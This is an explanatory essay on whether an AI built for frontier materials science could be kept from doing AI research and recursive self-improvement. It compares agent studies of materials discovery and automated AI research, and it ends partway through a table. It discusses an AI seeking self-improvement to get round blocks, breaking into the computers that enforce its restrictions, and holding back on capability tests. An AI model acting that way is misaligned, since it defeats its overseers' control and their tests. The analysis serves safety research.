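# Whether an AI able to do frontier science can be kept from improving AI

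## The question and where it comes from

Some proposals for making the first very powerful AI systems safe involve building a system for a single large scientific job and giving it as little other ability as possible. The job might be designing advanced materials, such as alloys, catalysts or molecular machine parts that no human team could work out. The developer might not want the same system to be able to work out how to build a better AI. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a system could be that capable at materials design without also being able to improve AI.

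AI research ability is the ability to make AI systems more capable by finding better algorithms, data, training methods or chips. If the materials system has this ability and uses it, it could produce a more capable system that nobody has tested, and that system might then build a third. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. A developer who meant to run one limited, well-tested system would then have a series of systems and would have tested only the first.

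Several writers have discussed building AI with deliberately uneven abilities. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a model that learns and thinks about only science, engineering and mathematics. *bounded ai might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues for systems that are strong in the abilities people want and weak in those that would make them dangerous. One of its examples is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the structures of proteins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the most demanding version, because he requires the limited system to still be strong enough to do something very large.

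### The pivotal task

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for that minimum in September 2021, in a long online debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful. He starts from a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Once developers can build AGI and scale it up to dangerous levels, he expects at best a period of three months to two years in which only a few of them have it. After that, he expects that too many will have it and one of them will run it without adequate care. He concludes that one of the early few has to use its own system during that period to change the situation permanently.

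A pivotal task is a task that would stop later, unsafe AI systems from causing a catastrophe, and the plan to carry it out is a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example is building self-replicating nanosystems and using them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power the task needs. He says he has a different, easier act in mind but does not name it.

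This minimum rules out many systems that look safe. When Ngo asked about an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics, Yudkowsky replied that if machine-readable proofs alone were enough for a pivotal act, they would immediately become the obvious line of research, but he knew of no such act. He thought an AI that only interprets data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would probably be less dangerous than one doing active science, but he saw no pivotal use for it either. On his account, the weakest system worth building has to invent things that work in the physical world.

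The question about materials and AI research doesn't depend on the forecast, which many people won't accept. Ngo himself was quite uncertain about the geopolitics and the length of the window, and he expected such systems to be used first to create wealth and produce useful scientific advances. A company that only wants to sell better battery materials still has to know whether its system could also design a stronger AI.

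### Choosing the least dangerous thinking

More than one task might be large enough, so a developer needs some way to choose. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs built just after it from destroying the world. He considers a plan least dangerous if it needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan has fewer physical steps that look risky in the ordinary sense.

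Ngo suggested a pivotal act that involves no machinery, in which the AI makes progress on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) faster than humans can. Yudkowsky ranked this as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because it seemed to him to require writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. Ngo objected that these are intellectual problems, a long way from achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, and that a problem is dangerous to give an AI when solving it puts other, harmful strategies within easy reach.

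The rule also applies inside the system. If some kind of thinking is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AI should do as little of it as possible. Yudkowsky's example is a search for ways to reach a goal using strategies from every field at once. He would keep most routine searches within one field and allow wider ones only rarely, with the programmers giving permission beforehand, watching the search, and checking the results. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a set of design principles for a limited AI, written as fiction, has a version closer to the materials case. An AI should not reason about its operators while it is working out how to build the head of a molecular manipulator. Its designers should also list what it may think about, which is safer than listing what it may not.

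A minimal system is an AI with only the abilities that its pivotal task requires. For a task in materials science, it would ideally know chemistry, physics and a good deal of engineering, but nothing about how to train a neural network. The difficulty is that this knowledge may not be enough for the task. Yudkowsky guessed that, even in the good case, the first workable solution would be about 98 per cent avoiding topics the task doesn't need and 2 per cent thinking about a dangerous topic without producing a lethal plan.

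### Why AI research ranks as dangerous

A new material may be toxic or explosive, but it does not design further materials. AI research produces another AI, which may be more capable than the system that designed it. The developer may also understand the new AI less well, having run its checks on the earlier system. Tests of one system's behaviour, or methods for reading its internal workings, may not carry over to a successor with a different architecture.

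This concern recurs in the discussion beneath Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky was the main contributor. One comment there points to Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which improved itself to some extent but left Lenat to handle every problem of control. The commenter expects this pattern to continue, with AI algorithms that create other AI algorithms helping to make them more capable but not helping at all to keep them under control. That is a strong claim, and another participant disputes it. A weaker claim is enough to support the ranking, though. If AI systems speed up capability work more than they speed up the work of understanding the results, the developer falls further behind with each round.

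The Arbital entry describes a type of system meant to avoid this. A non-self-improving system (abbreviated KANSI on Arbital) is a powerful AI that is built from algorithms its makers understand and does not extensively modify itself. The example is an AI that cracks protein folding and builds nanotechnology by running algorithms akin to deep learning on a computing cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. Its advantage over other systems comes from the amount of computing power, so it doesn't need to invent its own algorithm. People constantly monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve, and do not have it improve itself. If this could work, several hard alignment problems would become much simpler, including how to limit dangerous abilities.

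The word "extensive" makes the definition somewhat vague. Ordinary training changes a neural network's weights, which could be called self-improvement, but the comments treat it as harmless here because the makers still understand the algorithm. A reader asks about an agent that gradually replaces its starting set of features (the patterns it looks for in data) with better ones it has found. It is unclear whether the definition covers that agent.

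Half of the example has since come true. AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well, runs on algorithms its makers chose, and does not modify itself. But it can't build nanotechnology or do much else. It shows that a system can solve a famous scientific problem without improving itself, but not whether such a system could do the far broader engineering in the second half of the example.

### Four ways a science system could improve AI

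Read literally, the definition covers only what a system does to itself. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagrees with Yudkowsky and sees no meaningful line between that and AI systems designing AI. Separating four routes still helps a developer decide what to forbid, because a rule that closes one can leave the others open.

The most familiar case is self-improvement, in which an AI changes its own weights, code or tools to become more capable. A materials AI whose search through crystal structures runs too slowly might rewrite the search code, and the new code might work just as well on problems unrelated to crystals. Yudkowsky's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* (2016) argues that such a system would by default look for ways around simple blocks, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*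 disputes that the incentives are so straightforward. Giving the AI a limited task does not automatically remove the problem. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes systems that carry out bounded orders, and claims only that their makers could in principle limit their power to what the task needs, if they can solve the associated safety problems.

In successor design, an AI designs or trains a different, more capable AI and is itself unchanged, so a monitor that checks only for changes in the first system's weights will detect nothing. Some writers think AI is more likely to progress this way than by self-modification. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued that the most direct path to explosive growth in AI ability is the automation of AI research and development, and that agents which transform themselves have no natural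 role in it. If he is right, a ban on self-modification blocks only the less important route.

A system may also build tools to help with its own task. In Arbital's example, humans cannot rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, but they get much of the same benefit by building pocket calculators. An AI that cannot change its own code might do something similar. Materials science researchers already train neural networks to use in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations, and an AI that did the same would be doing machine learning as a routine part of chemistry. Most such tools would be harmless, and forbidding all machine learning would rule out a standard method of the field. But a developer who allows it has to decide where a helpful tool turns into a more capable AI.

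Finally, the system may produce results that people then use to build AI. A better semiconductor or a better way to carry heat out of a chip gives AI developers more computing power, even if the system that found it has no knowledge of neural networks. Sometimes this use is intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would estimate probabilities and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One of its three main proposed uses is to help people build smarter AI safely. Such a system could speed up the development of its replacement without ever changing its own code.

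### Two meanings of "kept from"

Keeping a system from doing AI research can mean that the system lacks the ability. It can also mean that the system has the ability but does not use it, either because of its training or because something external, such as a filter on requests, blocks it. Anthropic's 2026 restrictions on AI research are of the second kind, since they leave the ability in place.

In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky used cars to distinguish a system that refuses a task from one that can't do it. He argued that a developer might manage to build a system that can drive red cars but refuses to drive blue ones, but couldn't build an excellent driver of red cars that is unable to drive blue ones merely because its training never included any. Ngo thought abilities could be separated more easily than that, and that a system could lack a skill such as long-term memory if nothing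 in its training had called for it. The comparison doesn't settle whether materials design and AI research are as closely related as driving red and blue cars. It does make clear that leaving AI research out of a system's training doesn't by itself establish that the system can't do it.

The two claims need different evidence. A developer's claim that the ability is missing needs evidence that people tried hard to bring it out, with good tools and some additional training, and failed. The tools matter because, as *bounded ai might be viable* points out, a model can gain abilities when it becomes part of a larger system, such as software that lets it act in many steps. A single clear success refutes the claim, while a low score on one ordinary test supports it only weakly, since a system that cannot do the work and one that is holding back would produce the same score.

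If a developer claims that a system can improve AI but won't, a test of that ability is irrelevant, because everyone already agrees that the system would pass. The developer has to show that the restraint will hold for as long as the system is in use, including when users try to get around it and in situations that no test covered. A lapse is also worse than a failed test, because the better AI may already exist by the time anyone notices.

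A developer who chooses restraint still depends on the model lacking some abilities. The same 2025 post notes that controls added after training work only on a model too weak, in some respects, to get around them. If a materials AI can do AI research and only an outside barrier stops it, it must therefore lack some other ability, such as the skill to break into the computers that run the barrier.

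## The argument that scientific ability includes the ability to do AI research

Some writers doubt that anyone could build a materials AI that is unable to improve AI. Their reasons come from several places and combine into one argument:

1. The pivotal task needs new research. A system can't complete it by applying methods that people already have.
2. A system that can do such research has a general ability to learn new fields, form hypotheses, write code and plan experiments.
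3. AI research is one of the fields that this general ability covers.
4. A system with the general ability can acquire the knowledge specific to AI research cheaply.

Therefore, the system could improve AI.

The conclusion concerns only whether the system has the ability, and leaves open whether a developer could keep the system from using it.

### Machine design as one intellectual activity

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.

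The inference is valid, but only because the definition contains the word "all". A minimal system surpasses people at some intellectual activities, and its developer hopes that machine design isn't one of them. Good's argument doesn't apply to that system unless someone shows that great ability in materials science comes with ability in machine design. Premises 2 to 4 are an attempt to show this.

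I. J. Good might not have accepted that the special knowledge needed for AI research is easy to acquire. He thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. If AI research had remained a branch of brain science, an AI built for materials science would have had to learn a large separate subject to do it. But developers now mostly train large neural networks on data, using mathematics and programming that many computational chemists already know.

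The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument without relying on a single quantity called intelligence. He calls a capacity G self-amplifying if increases in G bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability is one of his candidates. He then considers a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises with G. He argues that if people can build systems with more G than they have, and nothing intervenes, G grows explosively and H grows with it. His list of capacities people care about includes the ability to do science. He thinks many or most of these capacities are not self-amplifying and will grow explosively only if they correlate with one that is.

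Chalmers's argument depends on better programmers also being better scientists, but for a materials AI the correlation has to run the other way, with better scientists also being better AI researchers. In his definition, G "loosely tracks" H if, for every level *y* of H, there is some level *x* of G such that every system above *x* in G is also above *y* in H. With programming ability as G and scientific ability as H, this rules out a system with unlimited programming ability and no scientific ability, but not a superb materials scientist that is hopeless at AI research. To rule out that scientist as well, G has to be scientific ability and H has to be AI research ability. Even then, the level *x* of scientific ability that guarantees AI research ability might be far above what the pivotal task requires.

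The burden of proof changes too. Chalmers notes that his correlation has to hold within only one type of system, because building systems of that type would be enough for an explosion. The developer of a minimal system likewise needs only one type that people know how to build, but it must be one in which a system can be good at science without being good at AI research. Evidence that the two abilities usually go together doesn't rule this out, although it does suggest that separating them will take work.

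Chalmers briefly considered AI with deliberately limited capacities. He thought it might be a useful first step but was unsure it was feasible, since the best path to intelligence might be through general intelligence. He also expected it to be unstable in the long run because less limited systems would follow. He left open how closely different capacities correlate. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had challenged him at a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that G, the other capacities and the function linking them were all unspecified. The published paper does define the link, but it offers only candidates for G. The complaint still has some force, because nobody can say how far one ability follows another without choosing a way to measure both.

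### Does the task need new research?

Yudkowsky defends the first premise by arguing that if a pivotal act didn't require superhuman ability, people could do it now, and as far as he can tell no such act exists. This supports the view that the task is beyond people at present, but it doesn't show that the task needs new research, since a task can also be out of reach just because it is too large. For instance, there may be a known way to test each candidate material but too many candidates for any human team to test.

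In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky himself imagined an AI that might, through size alone, prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It would memorise a huge stock of shallow proof patterns by practising against itself, then search very deeply through combinations of them, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. An outer program could run the search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

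Yudkowsky gave Ngo three reasons to expect science to be harder than proving theorems. First, a computer can check a formal proof, whereas people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Second, a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. Third, science often requires new experiments, so the AI has to search for a set-up whose outcome would distinguish between rival hypotheses. Ngo replied that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics problems to people moving around in physical bodies.

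On Ngo's scale, a catalyst problem with an accurate simulation is close to the mathematical end. Self-replicating machinery that has to work outdoors is far from that end, because no simulation covers all the conditions it might face. The first premise is therefore plausible for Yudkowsky's example but doubtful for many commercial materials problems. A company that can turn its problem into a search with a reliable automatic test may never need the kind of system the rest of the argument describes.

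### Is research ability general?

Yudkowsky's first evidence for generality is the human brain, which has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". People design cars anyway, using abilities that evolved for other purposes. He had made this point years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson, who, by Yudkowsky's account, expected AI to need separate training in many fields. Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, generalised even more than he had argued systems would.

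Yudkowsky also warned that someone who doesn't know what two tasks have in common will think they are easier to separate than they are. Ngo pointed to the opposite bias, that people who don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. He said someone who knew nothing of eyes, ears or the brain areas behind them would be too quick to assume that any mind that sees must also hear. Ignorance of how research ability works therefore doesn't clearly support either side.

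The evidence from humans may not carry over to AI. Ngo observed that the genome can pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world almost from scratch. He thinks this pressure made people much better at unfamiliar tasks, and Yudkowsky agreed. A neural network is under less of this pressure because training can store an enormous number of specific patterns in its weights. A materials AI might therefore rely more on memory and less on general reasoning than an equally skilled human chemist. No one knows whether it could reach pivotal strength that way.

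Ngo's most concrete suggestion for a missing skill was long-term memory. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might interpret the results very well, yet forget what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky answered that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of, he thought, about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), went on to handle about 4,000. That tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. But even if the limit held, it would be the wrong one for a minimal system, because the developer wants a weakness that affects only AI projects, and poor memory would also hold back a long materials project.

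Much of their disagreement was about whether an AI that is very good at science would also pursue goals in the world. Ngo hoped for systems that understand a great deal but have little drive to act. If he is right, that removes one danger, but it does little to separate the ability to do materials science from the ability to do AI research. A system with no goals of its own could still answer a user who asked how to train a better model.

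Another challenge is that the general ability might be spread across several systems. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is AI that automates all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It says PASTA could be one system or a collection. In a collection, some AIs might write papers, others might design or criticise manufacturing processes, and others might judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, while manager AIs would assign the work. A developer could build such a collection for materials science and leave out AIs trained to do AI research.

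This weakens the second premise, but it may not avoid the argument's conclusion for long. Somebody has to choose the problems and notice when the whole approach is failing. While people do this, they can supply the general ability. Once manager AIs take over, the collection as a whole has whatever general ability the project demands, and the question becomes whether the collection, rather than any one member, can do AI research.

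### Does the ability extend to AI research, and at what cost?

If the general ability exists, it is hard to see why it wouldn't extend to AI research. An AI researcher reads papers, forms a hypothesis about what limits a model, writes code to test it and interprets the results. But Karnofsky's account can't settle the matter, for the same reason that Good's can't. It concerns a system that automates all of science and technology, which includes AI research by definition, and that definition doesn't cover a system for materials science.

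Yudkowsky's car comparison describes the overlap more exactly, and as slightly weaker. He grants that an AI built only to drive red cars never has to drive a blue one, but he claims that its ability would be extremely close to blue-car driving if its internal processing ever turned in that direction. Elsewhere in the exchange he says such a system would drive blue cars very well after a few alterations. A system that still needs those alterations does not yet have the ability, which matters to a developer who controls what alterations anyone can make.

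His one example from real models was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. It had convinced him that learning to multiply 27 by 18 is very close to learning to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, though he would have liked to say that a language model might learn the first without the second. This is modest evidence that an AI able to design materials could also do AI research, because the rectangle problem adds only one definition to the multiplication, and AI research adds much more than that to materials design.

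Karnofsky gives the best support for the fourth premise, which is about how hard the extra knowledge is to acquire. He distinguishes between using a huge number of examples to form a network's abilities and using a few examples to teach a network that already has them. In one of his scenarios, expensive trial and error first gives an AI generic abilities, such as learning from textbooks and thinking up solutions. The AI can then learn a science about as efficiently as a person does. If a materials AI were developed this way, it might need to do little more than read about AI research to learn it, and anyone who could give the system documents could supply the reading.

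However, some of what AI researchers know isn't in textbooks. Companies keep some of their training methods secret, and researchers pick up part of their skill by running large experiments, which take many chips. Drexler also distinguishes the ability to learn a subject from competence in it. A system could learn quickly and still know nothing about training neural networks. A developer has more control over whether this premise holds than over whether the others do, because it depends on what the system has read and can read. The developer has less control if the materials work itself uses machine learning, because the system then needs some of that knowledge to do the work.

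### The argument from order of arrival

Christiano (2022) makes another argument, which doesn't depend on how the two abilities are connected, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of responses to Yudkowsky. Christiano thinks AI will improve AI mostly by doing research and development the way people do, and will get better at this gradually. He therefore sees no crucial threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He expects AI to provide useful help, such as generating ideas and spotting problems with them, well before it can double the pace of AI research.

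He also argues that an AI capable of developing molecular nanotechnology will not appear without warning. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against any system that hides what it can do. Slightly less impressive systems will therefore come first. He expects that by the time an AI can develop nanotechnology, earlier systems will have either caused a catastrophe by more ordinary means or radically advanced human research and development. If those advances include AI research, AI will be able to do AI research before it can develop nanotechnology.

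Christiano makes this argument against Yudkowsky, but as Christiano understands him, both expect AI that can improve AI to arrive before AI that can design advanced nanotechnology. He takes Yudkowsky to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI makes superhuman contributions to other fields. Christiano expects a gradual process in which AI speeds up alignment research along with everything else.

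But the order in which abilities appear in the world doesn't determine which of them a particular system has. AlphaFold came after AlphaZero and can't play chess. We can infer that the nanotechnology system has the earlier abilities if it is the latest in a line of general models, each of which keeps the abilities of the one before. That may well be how development usually goes, but a developer who sets out to build a minimal system is deliberately departing from it, so we can't conclude from this argument that the attempt will fail. The argument also has little bearing on smaller tasks. AlphaFold solved a major scientific problem before AI systems could do much AI research, and a valuable battery material might have come just as early.

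The argument does more to weaken the case for building a minimal system. If other AI systems are already improving AI by the time this one can do its job, its inability to improve AI protects its developer from an untested successor but doesn't stop other developers from producing one. Christiano goes further and calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger through many contributions, including better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, even if no single one is decisive.

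### From some ability to a runaway loop

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion that the system could improve AI is quite weak, because a very small improvement satisfies it. A materials AI that finds a slightly better setting for training a small network has improved AI, but few people would worry about it. The worry is about a system that can match or beat the best human teams working on the most capable models.

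To reach that conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that the system would be about as good at AI research as at materials science, which the other four premises don't guarantee. A person with a general ability to learn can be a brilliant chemist and a mediocre programmer, and a system trained far more in chemistry than in anything else might be just as uneven.

Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed how much influence on the world an AI needs in order to do science. Ngo thought that good science takes much less of it than being a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities, since asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. Ngo answered that a system could have just a little of the ability to reason about such influence. The vaccine comparison works for copies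 of the same product, but it is less convincing for research, where slightly adjusting a known training method and inventing a better one may call for different levels of skill.

A runaway loop also requires each new system to be better than its maker at designing AI, with gains that don't shrink too quickly. The underlying assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If capability doubles each time, it takes seven. But if the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the total increase never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations there are.

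Chalmers says diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, his term for ways in which self-amplification could fail. He still finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He notes that the fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But one comparison between people is weak evidence for a claim about many generations of machines. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions lack adequate support and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivational, meaning that people or AI systems could build more capable AI but don't.

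Growth can also come from running more copies of an AI system, without making it smarter. In the interview *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman explained that if an AI worker can replace a human one, twice as many computers can run two of them on two different jobs. Better software and chips add to this. Karnofsky similarly says that PASTA might or might not lead to recursive self-improvement, but that systems only as good as people at making more such systems could cause explosive progress. On this view, a system that matches humans at AI research and is easy to copy would be enough for explosive progress, provided that the computing power is available.

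The loop would also have to run without people at every step that takes much time. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls this the weakest point of his own case and asks what happens if AI can automate only 99 per cent of what scientific and technological advance needs. If the remaining 1 per cent takes people as long as it did before, and nothing else can proceed until they finish, even infinitely fast AI speeds up the whole process by at most a factor of 100. That would still be an enormous change. A developer could therefore limit the loop by having people do one slow, necessary step, even if the system could do the rest.

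## Materials design and AI research compared task by task

The more materials design overlaps with AI research, the less a materials AI would still have to learn before it could improve AI. Both are long projects made up of many smaller jobs, some of which are the same. Recent papers on AI agents (language models that plan a task, run programs, read the results and decide what to do next) describe both kinds of project in enough detail to compare them.

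### A materials project, from old papers to a measured sample

*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. An agent started with about 72,000 crystal structures from existing databases and used a neural network to predict that temperature for each one. It kept the 1,524 with predictions above 4 kelvin and had GPT-5 read the papers on them to find out whether they had already been tested. After people checked GPT-5's answers, the list held 158 confirmed superconductors, 385 materials that do not superconduct and 981 unsettled cases.

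Agents can also read on a much larger scale. The agent in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retrieved over 400,000 papers on metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals that can trap gases. It linked the papers to crystal structures, kept 64,071 usable structures, and used increasingly computationally demanding simulations to narrow them to 11 candidates for capturing carbon dioxide from wet flue gas.

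Programs such as GNoME and MatterGen already propose new crystals in very large numbers, so the harder job is deciding which to make. Li and colleagues' agent used its 543 settled cases to train a second network that separates superconductors from other materials. It then ran that network on the unsettled cases, which led it to two families of metal compounds, hafnium-zirconium-rhenium and zirconium-vanadium-rhenium. Li and colleagues call training the second network "self-evolution". The name overstates a routine step, but the step does fit the definition of self-improvement, since the agent gave itself a new tool and became more capable.

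The researchers then made samples from both families by melting the metals together with an electric arc, checked their crystal structure with X-rays and measured how they behaved when cold. Guided by the results, the agent used both networks to search 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU-hours (equivalent to one chip running for 28 hours) and picked out 68,000. The researchers made one of these, and it superconducts at up to 6.5 kelvin, the highest temperature among the four new superconductors in the paper. One of the earlier samples, a compound of zirconium, vanadium and rhenium with a high predicted temperature, had formed correctly but was not a bulk superconductor. Li and colleagues attribute this to the magnetism of the vanadium atoms, which the simulations behind their training data leave out. Because the networks learned from those simulations, more searching with them would probably not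 have revealed the mistake.

Those simulations use density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for approximating how electrons behave in a material from quantum mechanics. DFT gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and researchers compare energies to judge whether a compound is stable. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading coding agent with access to a computing cluster can already write, run and debug a DFT calculation by itself. A whole study is harder because, as *DREAMS* (2025) points out, later calculations depend on earlier ones, so a single error can invalidate the conclusions.

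Pires and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the databases and models their group had built over a decade. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried. In four minutes and 20 seconds, it made 45 calls to these tools and proposed a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. It had dropped an earlier candidate because forming it would release so little energy that the atoms would probably end up in a disordered mixture. In its plan for making the compound, it specified the crucible and furnace temperatures and warned that the compound gives off phosphine, a toxic gas, on contact with water. The group checked the material's electronic properties by simulation but did not make a sample.

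The same agent, given only web search, proposed a compound already discussed in the literature. Much of its ability in materials science therefore came from data and tools that would be useless for AI research. But the agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5, an off-the-shelf general model inside a commercial coding assistant, and a developer could just as easily connect that model to tools for AI research.

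### Neural networks in place of quantum mechanics

DFT is too slow for many questions. To see how a material melts, or how ions move through a battery, researchers have to track the atoms over time. They calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny distance and calculate again. At 2 femtoseconds per step (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), simulating 20 picoseconds takes 10,000 steps. If each step took an hour of DFT, the simulation would take nearly 14 months.

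A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that predicts these forces without solving the quantum-mechanical problem again. Ko, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Potente*, describe the broadest of these networks as close to quantum-mechanical accuracy across large areas of chemistry, at a fraction of the cost. In a common design, the network looks at each atom and its neighbours and assigns the atom an energy. Adding these up gives the total energy *E*. The force on an atom in some direction *x* is then the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves that way:

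*F* = −d*E*/d*x*

To train the network, researchers adjust its weights to reduce its error on examples for which they have DFT results. A typical measure of the error is

loss = (*E* − *E*′)² + *w* Σ(*F* − *F*′)²

where *E*′ and *F*′ are the DFT values, the sum runs over all the forces, and *w* sets how much the forces count. Language models have a different loss, but the procedure is the same: measure the loss on some examples, work out how each weight affects it, change the weights slightly and repeat.

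Most of the skill lies in choosing the examples. Researchers often do this with a loop called active learning:

1. Run DFT on a starting set of atomic arrangements.
2. Train several networks on the results, each from different random weights.
3. Simulate the material with one of the networks, which produces new arrangements.
4. Compare the networks' predictions for each new arrangement. If they agree closely, the data already cover it. If they disagree somewhat, it is worth a new DFT calculation. If they disagree wildly, the atoms are probably in a physically impossible position, and the arrangement can go.
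5. Add the new results, retrain the networks, and repeat until the error is small on arrangements kept out of the training data.

In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) had an agent run this loop for a single layer of a crystal in which copper atoms hop between two positions. To save time, they used an existing potential in place of DFT. On its first attempt, the agent finished in 44 minutes and reported an average force error of 0.082 electronvolts per ångström, below the target of 0.10. But the model was unreliable for its purpose because the agent had simulated only 1 picosecond at a time, too short for any copper atom to hop, and had tested the model on equally short simulations.

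For the second attempt, Zhang and Yakobson gave the agent a paper on the method and told it to run each starting simulation for at least 20 picoseconds. This time the error began at 0.103, because the test now included the hops, and two rounds of active learning brought it down to 0.098. The agent's code was reliable both times, and the agent recovered unaided from the same two software errors. It was weak at judging whether a test was hard enough to be informative. AI researchers need that judgement too, since a language model can also do well on questions that closely resemble its training data.

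Some work on potentials is hard to tell apart from AI research. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) trained potentials on half a billion atomic structures. It worked out scaling laws, formulas for how the error falls as a model and its data grow, and used them to choose the model's size. It also introduced a new architecture in which the medium-sized model has 1.4 billion weights but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. Language model researchers use scaling laws and similar architectures for the same reasons.

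A materials AI might not need to do any of this itself. Bidoggia, Manko and colleagues (2025), in *AiiDA-TrainsPot*, say that building a potential takes specialised expertise in both machine learning and electronic-structure calculations, and they offer software that automates the loop. A developer could give a materials AI that software, or a finished potential, and leave out the machine-learning expertise. But a ready-made potential may work badly on an unfamiliar material, and *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) calls accuracy under the particular conditions of use a significant challenge. *Lang2MLIP* (2026) therefore describes a more flexible agent that looks at the latest errors and decides whether to sample, train, evaluate or stop. That agent needs to understand much more about training than an AI that only uses the software or a finished potential.

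### An AI research project

An AI research project often starts with a weakness, such as a small language model that takes too long to train. An agent reads the training code and suggests changes to the network's architecture, its data or the rule that updates its weights. It then writes the code for each one, runs it and keeps the changes that help.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an automated version of this search. Within ten rounds, the search cut the training time for nanoGPT, a small open language model, from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. In another task, it improved a reinforcement learning method, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent.

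Gains this large are not typical. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tested 18 ideas for a network that classifies photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and only two helped. The better one, which the agent adapted from a published method, raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent. The size of the gain may depend mostly on how much room for improvement the starting point left.

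Agents can also suggest far more changes than they can test. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 20 machine learning tasks, with 24 hours on one chip for each. A score of 1 matches the best published result. The agent averaged 0.684 when it chose among its ideas at random, and 0.729 when a language model first ran small pilot experiments and picked the most promising idea. A materials agent with 68,000 candidates and one furnace also has to choose which ones to test.

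Next, the researchers have to predict whether an improvement will still help in a much larger model. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, so a trial with a hundredth of each needs about one ten-thousandth of the computation. Earlier scaling-law studies produced conflicting results and were hard to reproduce, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million weights, if researchers tune the models rigorously and extrapolate carefully.

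Language models can do some of this forecasting. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 predicted the rest of a network's training run from its early results. Claude's average error was 0.045 when it also had details of the network and its training, and 0.58 when it had only the early results. The network had only one layer, so this is weak evidence about forecasting training runs for the largest models.

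The last step is a full training run, in which engineers spread one model across many thousands of chips and keep the run going when hardware fails. The agents described here worked at a far smaller scale.

### Which steps the two projects share

| Group | Job | In the materials project | In the AI research project |
|---|---|---|---|
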